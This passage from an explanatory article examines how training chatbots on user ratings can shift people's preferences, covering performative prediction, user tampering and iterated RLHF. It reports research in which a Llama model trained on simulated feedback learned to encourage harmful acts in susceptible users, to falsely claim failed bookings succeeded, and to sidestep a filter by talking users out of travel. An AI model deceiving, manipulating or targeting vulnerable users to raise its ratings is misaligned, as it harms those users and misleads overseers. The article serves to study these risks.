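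Their share stayed roughly the same. Anthropic had trained its reward model to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless responses. The model did not favor the answers in question as strongly as the thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did little to penalize them either. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader sometimes classified nearly identical responses differently. Still, the result suggests that a preference found in raw ratings can be much weaker in a reward model trained with other aims. In its own account of the study, Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of Claude to the next, so a developer can work against a preference found in its users' ratings.

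### Old comparisons, AI judges and written rules

Developers can also keep new human preferences out of the training data, often just to save money. One way is to reuse an old set of comparisons. Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF avoid collecting human data and rely on ready-made reward models or AI judgements. The largest recent public sets of human comparisons come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. A team that trains on one of these sets gets no information about how preferences have changed since the raters made their choices. But the raters may already have been used to chatbots, so old data excludes only the changes that came later. Old data also works less well, because its answers come from models other than the one being trained.

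Developers can also have an AI model judge which answer is better. Suppose a judge model learned from comparisons in 2024, when people picked the heavily formatted answer about sleep 73% of the time. By 2026, readers have grown tired of lists and would pick that answer only half the time, but the judge has no data on this change. If it reproduces the old rate, the new model learns people's 2024 preferences. If it always picks the answer it predicts most people would prefer, it picks the formatted one every time, so the new model's training data favors that answer in 100% of comparisons instead of 73%.

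AI labels therefore remove new human judgements but can still pass on an earlier model's preferences. If a chatbot had helped make people fond of lists by 2024, the judge would carry that influence into the 2026 model, even though its human readers no longer favoured lists. Successive models could keep the same style for years this way, even if no human preferred it.

Synthetic training text can have a similar effect. OpenAI generated some of Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If users' ratings shaped any of those models, they could also have influenced Astra, even if it wasn't trained on any ratings. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether these models also judged answers.

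Written principles give the judge a more stable standard than popular taste, because their wording doesn't change when users' tastes do. Anthropic, for example, gives its models a set of principles called a constitution, and one it has published is to choose the response "most respectful of everyone's privacy". But principles don't cover everything, and a judge told to choose the clearer answer has to apply whatever idea of clarity it learned in training. Developers can also fail to enforce their own principles. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written standard for model behavior, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, yet the company released the GPT-4o update.

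Where they apply, automatic checks are the most complete way to keep changed preferences out of the training data. In Lambert's example, a model writes one poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with "g" and another without that rule. The developer can label the first as the better answer to the full request without anyone reading either poem. The label doesn't depend on human taste, but the check also doesn't correct the poem's tone, which the model keeps from its earlier training.

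### Raters who ask a chatbot

Some of the choices that a developer records as human may come from a chatbot. A paid rater with hundreds of pairs to get through could paste each one into a chatbot and enter its choice. Suppose people pick the long answer 60% of the time and the chatbot always picks it. If a third of raters let the chatbot choose, the long answer wins about 73% of comparisons. The developer would see the same rise if people had come to like long answers more.

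The effect is like that of AI labels, except that the developer doesn't know about it and may be paying extra for human judgement. If the chatbot is an older version of the model in training, the developer trains the new model on the old one's preferences while believing they are the raters'.

Other raters might ask the chatbot for an opinion and then make up their own minds. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, working with a biased AI made even people's own first answers more biased. If raters comparing chatbot answers respond the same way, the influence link and the return link could both operate through one person in one working day.

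How often this happens at the large laboratories is unknown. Anthropic's system card covers its standards for crowd workers' pay and working conditions, but not whether the workers may use AI while rating. OpenAI mentions in its form for Astra that vendors and experienced professionals create training data, but does not describe the tools they use.

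## When would training reward a model for changing its users?

A chatbot can change its users' tastes even if nothing in its training favoured the change. Suppose raters like lists, so a developer trains a chatbot to write them, and after a year of reading lists the chatbot's users like them even more. The stronger taste is a side effect, because the training would have produced the same chatbot even if nobody's taste could change. If the developer then trains a successor on these users' ratings, their stronger taste for lists will still influence its training.

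Training can also favour a behaviour because it changes users. A chatbot might learn to make people like lists because people who like lists rate its answers more highly. Influence that is only a side effect can shift tastes in any direction, including towards boredom with lists, while influence that training selects for shifts them towards whatever earns higher ratings. This selected influence should become more effective as training methods improve.

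### Credit for later ratings

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn a high total reward, so whether training favors changing users depends on which rewards the total includes. Suppose a user rates answers from 0 to 10 and gives each plain answer a 5. The chatbot could use its first answer to persuade the user to like a style that it writes better. The user finds this slightly annoying and rates that answer 4, but rates the next one 8. Changing the user's preference lowers the first rating by 1 point and raises the second by 3.

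| | First rating | Second rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Shift the user first | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Suppose two learners have the same user and the same choice between a plain answer and one that shifts the user's preferences. The plain answer gets a rating of 5 and leads to a total of 10 over two answers, while the other gets a 4 but leads to a total of 12. A one-step learner, trained to maximise only the rating of its current answer, gives the plain answer. A two-step learner shifts the user because it also gets credit for the later rating that its earlier answer influenced.

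Many algorithms give later rewards less weight. Gilbert and colleagues explain that this discounting reduces a reward's importance by a constant factor at each step. If the factor is $\gamma$, shifting the user increases the total discounted reward when $3\gamma > 1$, or $\gamma > 1/3$. The later gain counts for 2.7 points when $\gamma$ is 0.9, which exceeds the one point lost earlier, but for only 0.6 when $\gamma$ is 0.2.

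Ordinary RLHF doesn't meet this condition. Developers usually keep the reward model fixed while they train the policy against it, so an answer's score doesn't depend on how the answer later changes a user's taste. The policy may still learn to flatter or mislead if the reward model scores such answers well. A developer could meet the condition by training on long conversations with real or simulated users whose tastes change along the way, and counting their later ratings towards the reward for the policy's earlier answers.

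One-step training does not remove every reason to influence people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but makes the user trust the recommendations less. If a misleading headline gains 1 point now and loses 3 later, the one-step learner uses it because its training leaves out the later loss, while the two-step learner avoids it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring training over longer periods.

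Counting reward over a longer period can also favor changing the user. Carroll and colleagues proved this for a simplified case in which a person can have one of two sets of preferences and can't go back after changing. If the AI can earn a higher average reward from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then over a long enough period the best strategy always includes making the change. For example, if the change loses the AI 100 points once and then adds 1 point to every rating, the gains make up for the loss after 100 ratings.

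### Learners that were supposed to ignore the future

A developer might therefore train only on immediate reward and accept the risk of clickbait. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that this is harder than it sounds. They call an incentive "hidden" if a behaviour would improve a learner's performance but the learner acts as though it would not. In the example above, the incentive to shift the user is hidden from the one-step learner. They suspected that changing the training procedure could reveal such an incentive even if the performance measure stayed the same.

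To test this, the researchers had a learner play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. As in the ratings example, cooperating lowers the learner's reward now, by half a point, and raises it at the next step, by one point. After the first step, a learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. But the researchers set the learners to maximise only immediate reward, so the learners should have defected.

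In Krueger and colleagues' game, simple learners almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this change, the learners often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Cooperating at one step raises a learner's score at the next, so the program is more likely to copy that learner, along with its tendency to cooperate. A test based on predicting numbers gave similar results.

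Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates how much reward each action brings, sometimes failed without any population. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. In this set-up it usually repeated its previous action, so cooperation mostly followed cooperation, which gave a reward of 0, and defection mostly followed defection, which gave −0.5. As a result, the algorithm attributed to the current action a benefit that came from the previous one.

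Krueger and colleagues tried to fix the problem by moving each learner to a different copy of the game after every step, so that another learner collected the benefit of its cooperation. This "context swapping" reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the simple learners, but in small populations with very frequent replacement, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

They also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article to one type of user always increased that type's interest in the article's topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Every recommender therefore changed its users as a side effect. Population-based training made recommenders more accurate, and it made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, those from population-based training had changed their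 users more than equally accurate ones trained without it, so selection added to the side effect. Context swapping did not work well here.

A chatbot company could do something similar without using the algorithm. Suppose it releases several versions, each trained only on single answers, and keeps the one whose users are most satisfied six months later. If one version happened to make its users easier to satisfy, the company would tend to keep it. Gilbert and colleagues call companies' strategic choices about which models to deploy "human-driven RL", with people doing the work of the learning algorithm.

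Retraining can have the same effect. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommenders that choose one video at a time but learn from a long-term measure, such as how long the user keeps watching in that session. Each choice gets credit for everything the person watches afterwards. Some practitioners told them that repeatedly deploying and retraining such a system should eventually make it behave like one trained to plan ahead.

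To reduce flattery after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage answers that please people at first but disappoint them later. But it could also reward a model for changing people so that they become easier to please.

### Estimating the shift before release

Researchers first studied this problem in detail in recommender systems, because developers were already training some of them to maximise engagement over long periods. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analysed it with causal influence diagrams, which map how a system's decisions affect its rewards. One path runs from a recommendation, through the user's preferences, to the user's later clicks. They call a system's exploitation of that path user tampering. In their simulation of a simple media recommender,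 a standard Q-learning algorithm learned to tamper in this way. They also argued that remedies for similar kinds of tampering would not work against user tampering.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to forecast, before a recommender is released, how it would change users' preferences. A network estimates a person's current preferences from a record of the items they saw and the ones they chose. An assumed choice model uses that estimate to predict what the person will pick next, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match people's actual choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program has it offer items to a simulated person, draws a choice from the predictions, adds that choice to the history and repeats.

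Forecasting how a person's preferences will change doesn't establish whether the change is bad. To judge that, the researchers used two baselines they considered fairly safe: the person's initial preferences, and the preferences the person would develop if the system recommended items at random, which they treated as an approximation to having no recommender. They then asked how highly the person would value the recommended items under each set of preferences.

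For example, suppose a recommender has turned someone into a fan of political rant videos, which they now value at 8 points each but would have valued at 3 under their initial preferences. The 5-point gap measures how far the recommender has moved them. To penalise such gaps, Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender to maximise the sum of three scores: the value of its items under the person's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had after random recommendations.

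The method was tested on simulated users who gradually adopted tastes that the recommendations seemed likely to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The table gives average total scores from 1,000 simulated interactions for recommenders trained directly on these users.

| Preferences used to value the items | One-step training | Long-term training | Long-term training with penalty |
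|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Long-term training produced the most engagement, but users with their initial preferences would have found the items worthless. The penalty nearly eliminated that gap but reduced engagement by about 30%. One-step training moved users in the same direction, though less strongly.

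A real developer could not train on users' true preferences, so the researchers repeated the test with the network's forecasts. The penalty still worked. By the true preferences, the three scores summed to 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. However, the unpenalised recommender's total was 7.17 by the forecasts, more than twice its true score. A developer relying on the forecasts would still have ranked the two recommenders correctly.

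Carroll and colleagues chose a simulation in which long-term training would have something to exploit, so the results don't show how often real recommenders do this. The method also needs a sufficiently accurate choice model. The second baseline is harder to apply to chatbots. People can still watch randomly chosen videos, but a chatbot that gives random answers is useless, so we would learn little from a month of someone using one about how their tastes would develop without a chatbot.

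### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) extended this work to language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already had safety training, and at the start it behaved well in nearly all of their settings.

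The model learned to behave badly within a few rounds. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to use drugs, steal or be violent. They rewarded it for supporting them, and it began to encourage them. In another, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed in a way the user couldn't see, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The model also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters, became more harmful too.

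Most real users would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of the simulated users rewarding harmful answers. The model learned to give harmful answers to those users and behaved appropriately with the rest. It could distinguish the two groups by using background information in the conversation. In the main experiment, this information described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the descriptions didn't mention these traits.

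The other 98% of users offer little protection. Suppose a harmful answer gains 3 points from a susceptible user and loses 3 from anyone else. Giving it to everyone loses an average of 2.88 points per user, but giving it only to the susceptible 2% gains an average of 0.06 across all users. Training favours targeting them because the gain, though tiny, is positive.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of fix. The first was to mix standard safety data into every round of training. Even when safety data made up 75% of the mix, it did not reduce the harmful behaviour much. It did improve the models' scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could give a developer false confidence. Those tests had often missed the problem even before the safety data was added, especially when only 2% of users were susceptible.

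The second fix used another model, GPT-4o mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had more trouble recognising this as harmful.

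These experiments are good evidence that training on ratings can teach a chatbot to find and exploit a small group of users, but weaker evidence that it would reward a chatbot for changing what people prefer. The therapy conversations were one message long, so the chatbot could not change a user's preferences to earn a better rating later. The simulated users already wanted approval, and the chatbot learned to supply it.

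In a setting closer to the two-step example, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. The chatbot's advice affected what the user did, and the user's experience then affected a later rating. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. But Williams and colleagues programmed the users to enjoy the harmful choice, a set-up they describe as unrealistic. The simulation also recorded an action and a rating within one short conversation, which doesn't show that users acquired a lasting taste. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and was not significantly more harmful than with one or two steps.

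They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF can lead models to mislead real people checking answers to factual and coding questions. The GPT-4o episode did involve real users' ratings, but flattery can raise users' ratings without changing their tastes.

### Which preferences should count?

Penalising a change in preferences requires deciding which preferences to protect. Reinforcement learning offers little help with that decision. Lambert and colleagues note that it developed around problems such as controlling machines, where the same action in the same situation is supposed to earn the same reward every time. Carroll and colleagues dropped that assumption in their 2024 paper.

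They describe the world at step $t$ by its state, $s_t$, and the person by a "cognitive state", $\theta_t$, which covers anything that affects how the person judges the AI, including moods and beliefs as well as preferences. The AI takes an action, $a_t$, which can change both:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This expression is the probability of each possible next state of the world and the person. Every cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, so the same person may score the same action differently after their cognitive state changes. The researchers call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. The AI's objective is still to maximise a sum of scores, but somebody has to choose which cognitive states' reward functions to use for those scores.

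In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob originally gives the AI 10 points for doing nothing and −100 for showing him conspiracy theories. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then gives 100 points for conspiracy theories and −100 for doing nothing. If the AI stops showing them, he returns to his original state. The next table compares three steps of doing nothing with three steps of conspiracy theories.

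| Preferences that count | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 | −300 |
| Current, at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Final | 30 | 300 |
| Endorsed on reflection, if these are Bob's original ones | 30 | −300 |

Under current preferences, Bob's first exposure scores −100, and the next two score +100 each because he is already a believer. A recommender that maximises total clicks scores outcomes this way. Under final preferences, Bob judges everything as a believer, including the exposure that converted him. Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to this standard, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. Both standards reward the AI for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while his initial preferences do not.

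Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can either encourage her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she doesn't want encouragement. After exercising, she is energetic and wants the trainer to encourage her, even at times when she will be too tired to want it. A trainer optimizing for initial preferences would leave Diana on the sofa, while one optimizing for current or final preferences would get her to exercise. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but encourage Diana, and none of the three standards gives both results.

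Reflectively endorsed preferences can do both, if Bob on reflection would side with his original self and Diana with her energetic self. But that is a judgement about Bob and Diana, and it can't be derived from the numbers. One well-known proposal is to use what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Developers can't observe what a user would want under those conditions, so they have to guess, and if they guess wrong, they will impose that guess on the user.

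Serving a user's initial preferences causes problems even in cases like Bob's. If Bob is already a believer when the developer records his preferences, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will try to convert him back if he starts to doubt. Serving initial preferences also doesn't always prevent them from changing. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An AI serving that ambition would push him to become a poet, and he would then no longer want to be one.

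Adding up current ratings can even favour a change that neither version of the person wants. In another example, the original person gives 5 points when the AI does nothing and 0 when it influences them. The influenced person gives 25 and 20 for the same actions, so both would rather the AI did nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 points, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influenced person gives higher marks for everything. A chatbot trained on ratings could likewise earn higher ratings by making its users more generous raters, even if they liked its answers no better than before.

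Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards, and each either permitted some undesirable influence or prevented too much. The most cautious allows the AI to act only in ways that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. For both Bob and Diana, only doing nothing meets this standard. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a standard like this rules out every useful action, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

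### Changes worth having

People often use an AI because they want to change. A student may at first prefer a tutor that gives answers, then come to prefer hints after finding that they work better. A tutor that served the student's initial preferences would have to keep giving answers, and a penalty for changing preferences would penalize good teaching. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main value may lie in how they influence people.

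Developers can't rely on a model's stated reasons to distinguish teaching from manipulation, even when the model appeals to the user's own good. When Williams and colleagues gave one of their therapy models a private space to reason before answering, its reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice by citing the user's well-being. This is weak evidence of why the model gave the advice, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

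Krueger and colleagues suggest the more modest aim of giving a system no incentive to change people's preferences. They generally prefer this to giving it an incentive to keep preferences fixed, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. A developer could apply this to the tutor by rewarding it when students solve new problems without help and leaving their later ratings of the tutor out of its reward. Students might still come to prefer hints, but making them easier to please would not increase the tutor's reward.

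This seems a better default than penalising every change, at least where developers can measure something like unaided problem-solving. It is less useful for tone and style, where ratings are often the only measure available. It also doesn't prevent side effects. The chatbot that writes lists because raters like them would still strengthen its readers' taste for lists.

Education often differs from manipulation in how the change happens. Diana might be glad to take up exercise because the trainer showed her good evidence, but resent it if the trainer made her feel guilty. Carroll and colleagues' framework can't directly represent this difference, because its reward functions score the AI's actions, not the change from one set of preferences to another. They suggest extending it so that people can also express preferences about how their preferences change.

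## What happens when model and preferences adapt to each other?

A chatbot that shifts its users' taste by a few percentage points may have little long-term effect. But if the developer trains a successor on the shifted taste, and the successor shifts it again, the changes might add up, fade out or never settle. The outcome depends on how strongly people react to each model and on what else the developer puts in the training data.

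### Retraining until nothing changes

The basic theory comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), a group that included Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in the paper that founded the field of performative prediction. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that people produce once a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. At each retraining, the developer picks the parameters with the lowest average error on the data that the current model, $\theta_t$, has induced:

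$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}\big(\theta,\ \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)\big)$$

The simplest example in "Performative Prediction" is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, and the same arithmetic works for formatting preferences. Suppose a model predicts what share of users prefer a list to a plain paragraph. If it predicted 50%, the real share would be 60%. The higher the prediction, the more lists the chatbot writes, and every point above 50% raises the real share by 0.3 points. A prediction of 60% therefore leads to a real share of 63%. The next model predicts 63%, which leads to 63.9%, and the one after that leads to 64.2%. The numbers settle at 64.3%. A model that predicts this share is performatively stable, meaning that retraining returns the same model.

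A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if no other model would do better after people had reacted to it. If $\mu$ is the original lead over 50% and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly people respond, the two predictions exceed 50% by

$$\text{stable: } \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{optimal: } \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

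In the example, the optimal model predicts 75%, but the real share rises only to 67.5%. The exaggerated prediction also makes users more alike and so easier to predict, which lowers the average squared error to 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable model. Ordinary retraining leads to the stable model, so a developer would have to account for people's reactions to reach the optimal one. When people respond weakly, the two models make similar predictions. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the stable model predicts 60.5% and the optimal one 61.1%.

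Stability is also much easier to check than optimality, because the developer only has to retrain on current data and see whether the model changes. To find the optimal model, the developer would have to know how people would react to models it has never released (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

But a developer could easily misread a stable result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them. The stable model in the example predicts the share of list-lovers exactly, so the developer could not tell from fresh data that 4.3 points of that share exist only because of the model.

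### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if three conditions hold. The error must have a clear minimum, rising at least at a certain rate (call it $\gamma$) as the parameters move away from the best ones. Small changes in the data must have only a limited effect on training, with $L$ as the limit. And people must not respond too strongly. If two models differ by some amount, the data they induce may differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times that amount, where

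$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$. In the list example, this factor is 0.3, so the gap falls from 4.3 points to 1.3 and then 0.4. If a one-point change in the model's prediction moved people's preferences by more than one point, each retraining would move the model further from the stable point until nearly everyone preferred lists.

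Retraining can also cycle without settling. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the most extreme form of counterperformativity, the outcome is always the opposite of what the model predicts. Suppose all users dislike lists whenever the model predicts that at least half of them like lists, and all like them whenever it predicts less than half. No stable model exists, and with each retraining the prediction alternates between 0% and 100%.

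The theory leaves out people's memory as well as exogenous drift. It assumes that releasing the same model twice produces the same data, as if someone who had read lists for five years would react like a newcomer. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions in which people's reactions also depend on their current state.

Neural networks are a further difficulty because their error generally doesn't have the single clear minimum that the theorem requires. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem so that the data depend on a model's predictions rather than its parameters. This suits chatbots better, because users see only the answers, and two networks with quite different parameters can give the same answers.

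### Repeated RLHF with people who never change

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) applied this framework to RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They repeated the whole RLHF process, each time collecting comparisons of the latest policy's answers, so each reward model influenced the answers its successor learned from. A reward model would be stable if training a policy against it, then retraining the reward model on comparisons of that policy's answers, produced the same reward model.

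They conclude that the theorem generally doesn't apply, because the condition on sensitivity fails. A small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the best policy. They gave the penalty for straying from the starting model a weight of 0.0001. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the odds between two answers by $e$ to the power of their score gap divided by the weight. If two answers were equally likely before training and one scores 0.0005 higher, the ideal policy produces it 99.3% of the time. If retraining the reward model puts the same answer 0.0005 behind, the figure drops to 0.7%. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the example shows why nobody can assume that similar reward models lead to similar data. Convergence is therefore no longer guaranteed, though this doesn't show that repeated RLHF must be unstable.

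The process worked fairly well in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, which ran four rounds with a small policy (410 million parameters) and even smaller reward models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. The small reward models agreed with it more after each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and the policies still exploited some of the reward models' errors. Restarting every round from the original language model was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit an error.

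Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, clearly better than using only the latest batch. Similarly, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the current one can reach a stable model in a wider class of problems than retraining on the current round alone.

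In Wolf and colleagues' loop, though, only the answers change. The simulated rater is the same network in every round, so a comparison from the first round is still correct in the fourth. If people's tastes had changed, pooling comparisons across rounds would have mixed outdated judgements with current ones. The experiment therefore covers only the return link, not the influence link.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes how a policy can come to produce bad answers that the reward model overrates, and how retraining on those answers can reinforce the error instead of correcting it. The paper shows that ordinary RLHF leaves out part of the policy's true long-run reward, which is an answer's current score plus the effect that training on the answer will have on later scores. A policy optimized for both parts would avoid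 overrated answers, because the expected correction would count against them. Adding an approximation of the missing part improved the answers of a small Llama model.

Planning ahead helps in this case because the reward model is fitted to a fixed human standard. The two-step learner also planned ahead, but it gained by shifting its user's taste. Gauthier and colleagues found the collapse especially likely when a reward model is too simple to represent what people want. Wolf and colleagues' reward models were also far smaller than the network they imitated, yet their errors shrank, so size alone doesn't determine whether the collapse happens.

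### Users who drift towards what they see

A model of a closed loop has to let people's preferences change too. Wei and colleagues built one with three steps per round. In round $t$, $p_t(x)$ is the share of item $x$ in the AI's output, and a list of numbers, $w_t$, represents users' shared taste. Each item has a matching list of features, $\varphi(x)$, such as how formal or funny it is. The item's reward, $r_t(x)$, is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and it lies between −1 and 1.

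**Choice.** The AI offers $K$ items, and a user picks item $x_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\tau r_t(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\tau r_t(x_j)}}$$

The number $\tau$ sets how strongly reward affects users' choices. At zero, users pick at random, and at high values they nearly always pick the item with the highest reward. With two items, this choice rule is the Bradley–Terry formula.

**Retraining.** The developer trains the next model on a mixture of the items users picked and a fixed collection of reference data:

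$$p_{t+1}(x) = \eta\,H_t(x)\,p_t(x) + (1-\eta)\,q(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the proportion of user-selected output, $q(x)$ is item $x$'s share of the reference data, and $H_t(x)$ is the factor by which users' choices increase or reduce an item's share. When users choose from very many items, $H_t(x)$ is $e^{\tau r_t(x)}$ divided by its average over the model's output.

**Preference.** Users then move part of the way towards the average features of the new output, $\bar\varphi_{t+1}$:

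$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}$$

The adaptation rate $\beta$ is the fraction of the gap they close in one round. At $\beta = 0$, preferences would be fixed.

The AI in this system imitates the items that users picked, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. This is closer to training on popular posts or saved chats than to RLHF.

If the developer uses no reference data ($\eta = 1$), an item that users like slightly more than the rest gains share every round, and the gains compound. The mixture can stop changing only when users like all the remaining items equally. Wei and colleagues proved that any single item can become the whole output, with users' taste matching it exactly, if it starts with a large enough lead and users already lean towards it strongly enough. But if two items have the same features, users' choices can't favor one over the other. A chatbot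 could therefore lose all variety in style while still writing about every subject.

### A case with two items

The smallest example has two items, A with feature +1 and B with feature −1. A could be an answer with lists and B a plain paragraph. Choice sharpness is 1, users choose from a very large set, and there is no reference data. Users' taste is a single number, $w$, positive if they prefer A. A's reward is $w$ and B's is $-w$, so each round multiplies the odds of A by $e^{w}/e^{-w} = e^{2w}$.

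The model starts out writing A 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. Users start at $w = -0.05$, slightly preferring B. After the first round of choices, the odds are $1.5 \times e^{-0.1} = 1.357$, so A's share falls to 57.6%. The average feature of the output is $0.576 - 0.424 = 0.152$. With $\beta = 0.2$, users' taste becomes $0.8 \times (-0.05) + 0.2 \times 0.152 = -0.010$. Continuing in the same way gives these results:

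| Round | Users' taste, $w$ | A's share | A's share if taste stayed at −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.050 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | −0.010 | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| 2 | +0.021 | 57.1% | 55.1% |
| 3 | +0.049 | 58.1% | 52.6% |
| 4 | +0.081 | 60.5% | 50.1% |
| 5 | +0.122 | 64.3% | 47.6% |
| 10 | +0.531 | 96.1% | 35.6% |

For two rounds, users' choices reduce A's share. But they still mostly see A, so their taste keeps moving towards it, and in the second round they come to prefer it. From then on, choices and exposure both favour A, and it takes over. With fixed tastes, B overtakes A in the fifth round, and A's share is down to 1% by the fiftieth. Letting exposure change users' tastes therefore makes the outcome depend on the model's original habit instead of the users' original preference.

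The result depends on the speed of adaptation. From the same start, A takes over at $\beta = 0.07$, but at $\beta = 0.06$ A falls below half before users come to prefer it, and B takes over. Wei and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this starting point. For these two items, it guarantees that A will take over if A starts above 75% and users' taste starts at +0.5 or higher, but A can also take over without meeting these conditions.

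The direction of adaptation matters even more. Suppose users tire of what they see, so the preference step subtracts the average feature instead of adding it. A's share then falls to 45% by the sixth round, rises again, and swings around 50% by shrinking amounts, so neither item comes to dominate. Wei and colleagues discuss users whose reactions level off or vary with how close the output is to their taste, but in all these versions users move towards the output.

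### How reference data steadies the loop

Suppose part of the training data in every round comes from a fixed collection, half A and half B. If this reference data makes up 20% of the total, A still dominates in the example, but its share of the output settles at about 88% instead of reaching 100%. If the reference data makes up more than half, the output returns to an even split from any starting point, and users end up indifferent between the two.

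The lead is A's share minus B's. Near an even split, users' choices add $w$ to the lead. If users have fully adapted to the output, $w$ equals the lead, so one round of choices doubles it. Mixing in reference data then multiplies the doubled lead by $\eta$, the proportion of user-selected output, so the lead shrinks only if $2\eta$ is less than 1.

Wei and colleagues proved a general version. If $\eta$ is small enough, the model and its users converge to one equilibrium wherever they start. Their condition is

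$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2 + e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

Here $L_p$ limits how strongly the retrained model depends on the previous one, and $L_w$ limits how strongly it depends on users' taste. At a sharpness of 1, the theorem allows user-selected output to make up only about 0.3% of the training data. It requires far more reference data than the two-item case needs because it covers the worst possible arrangement of items. The theorem establishes that some amount of reference data always works, but is a poor guide to how much a developer would need.

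In this model, whoever chooses the reference collection also determines what users eventually like. At equilibrium, users' taste equals the average features of the output, which depend on the collection. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method is neutral about which qualities it preserves and that a developer could use it to filter content out.

Comparisons collected before a chatbot's release could serve as reference data, but they would hold its successor to people's earlier tastes, including any that people had good reason to drop. New human-written text would be more current, though some of its authors would already have picked up the chatbot's style.

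### Experiments with simulated users

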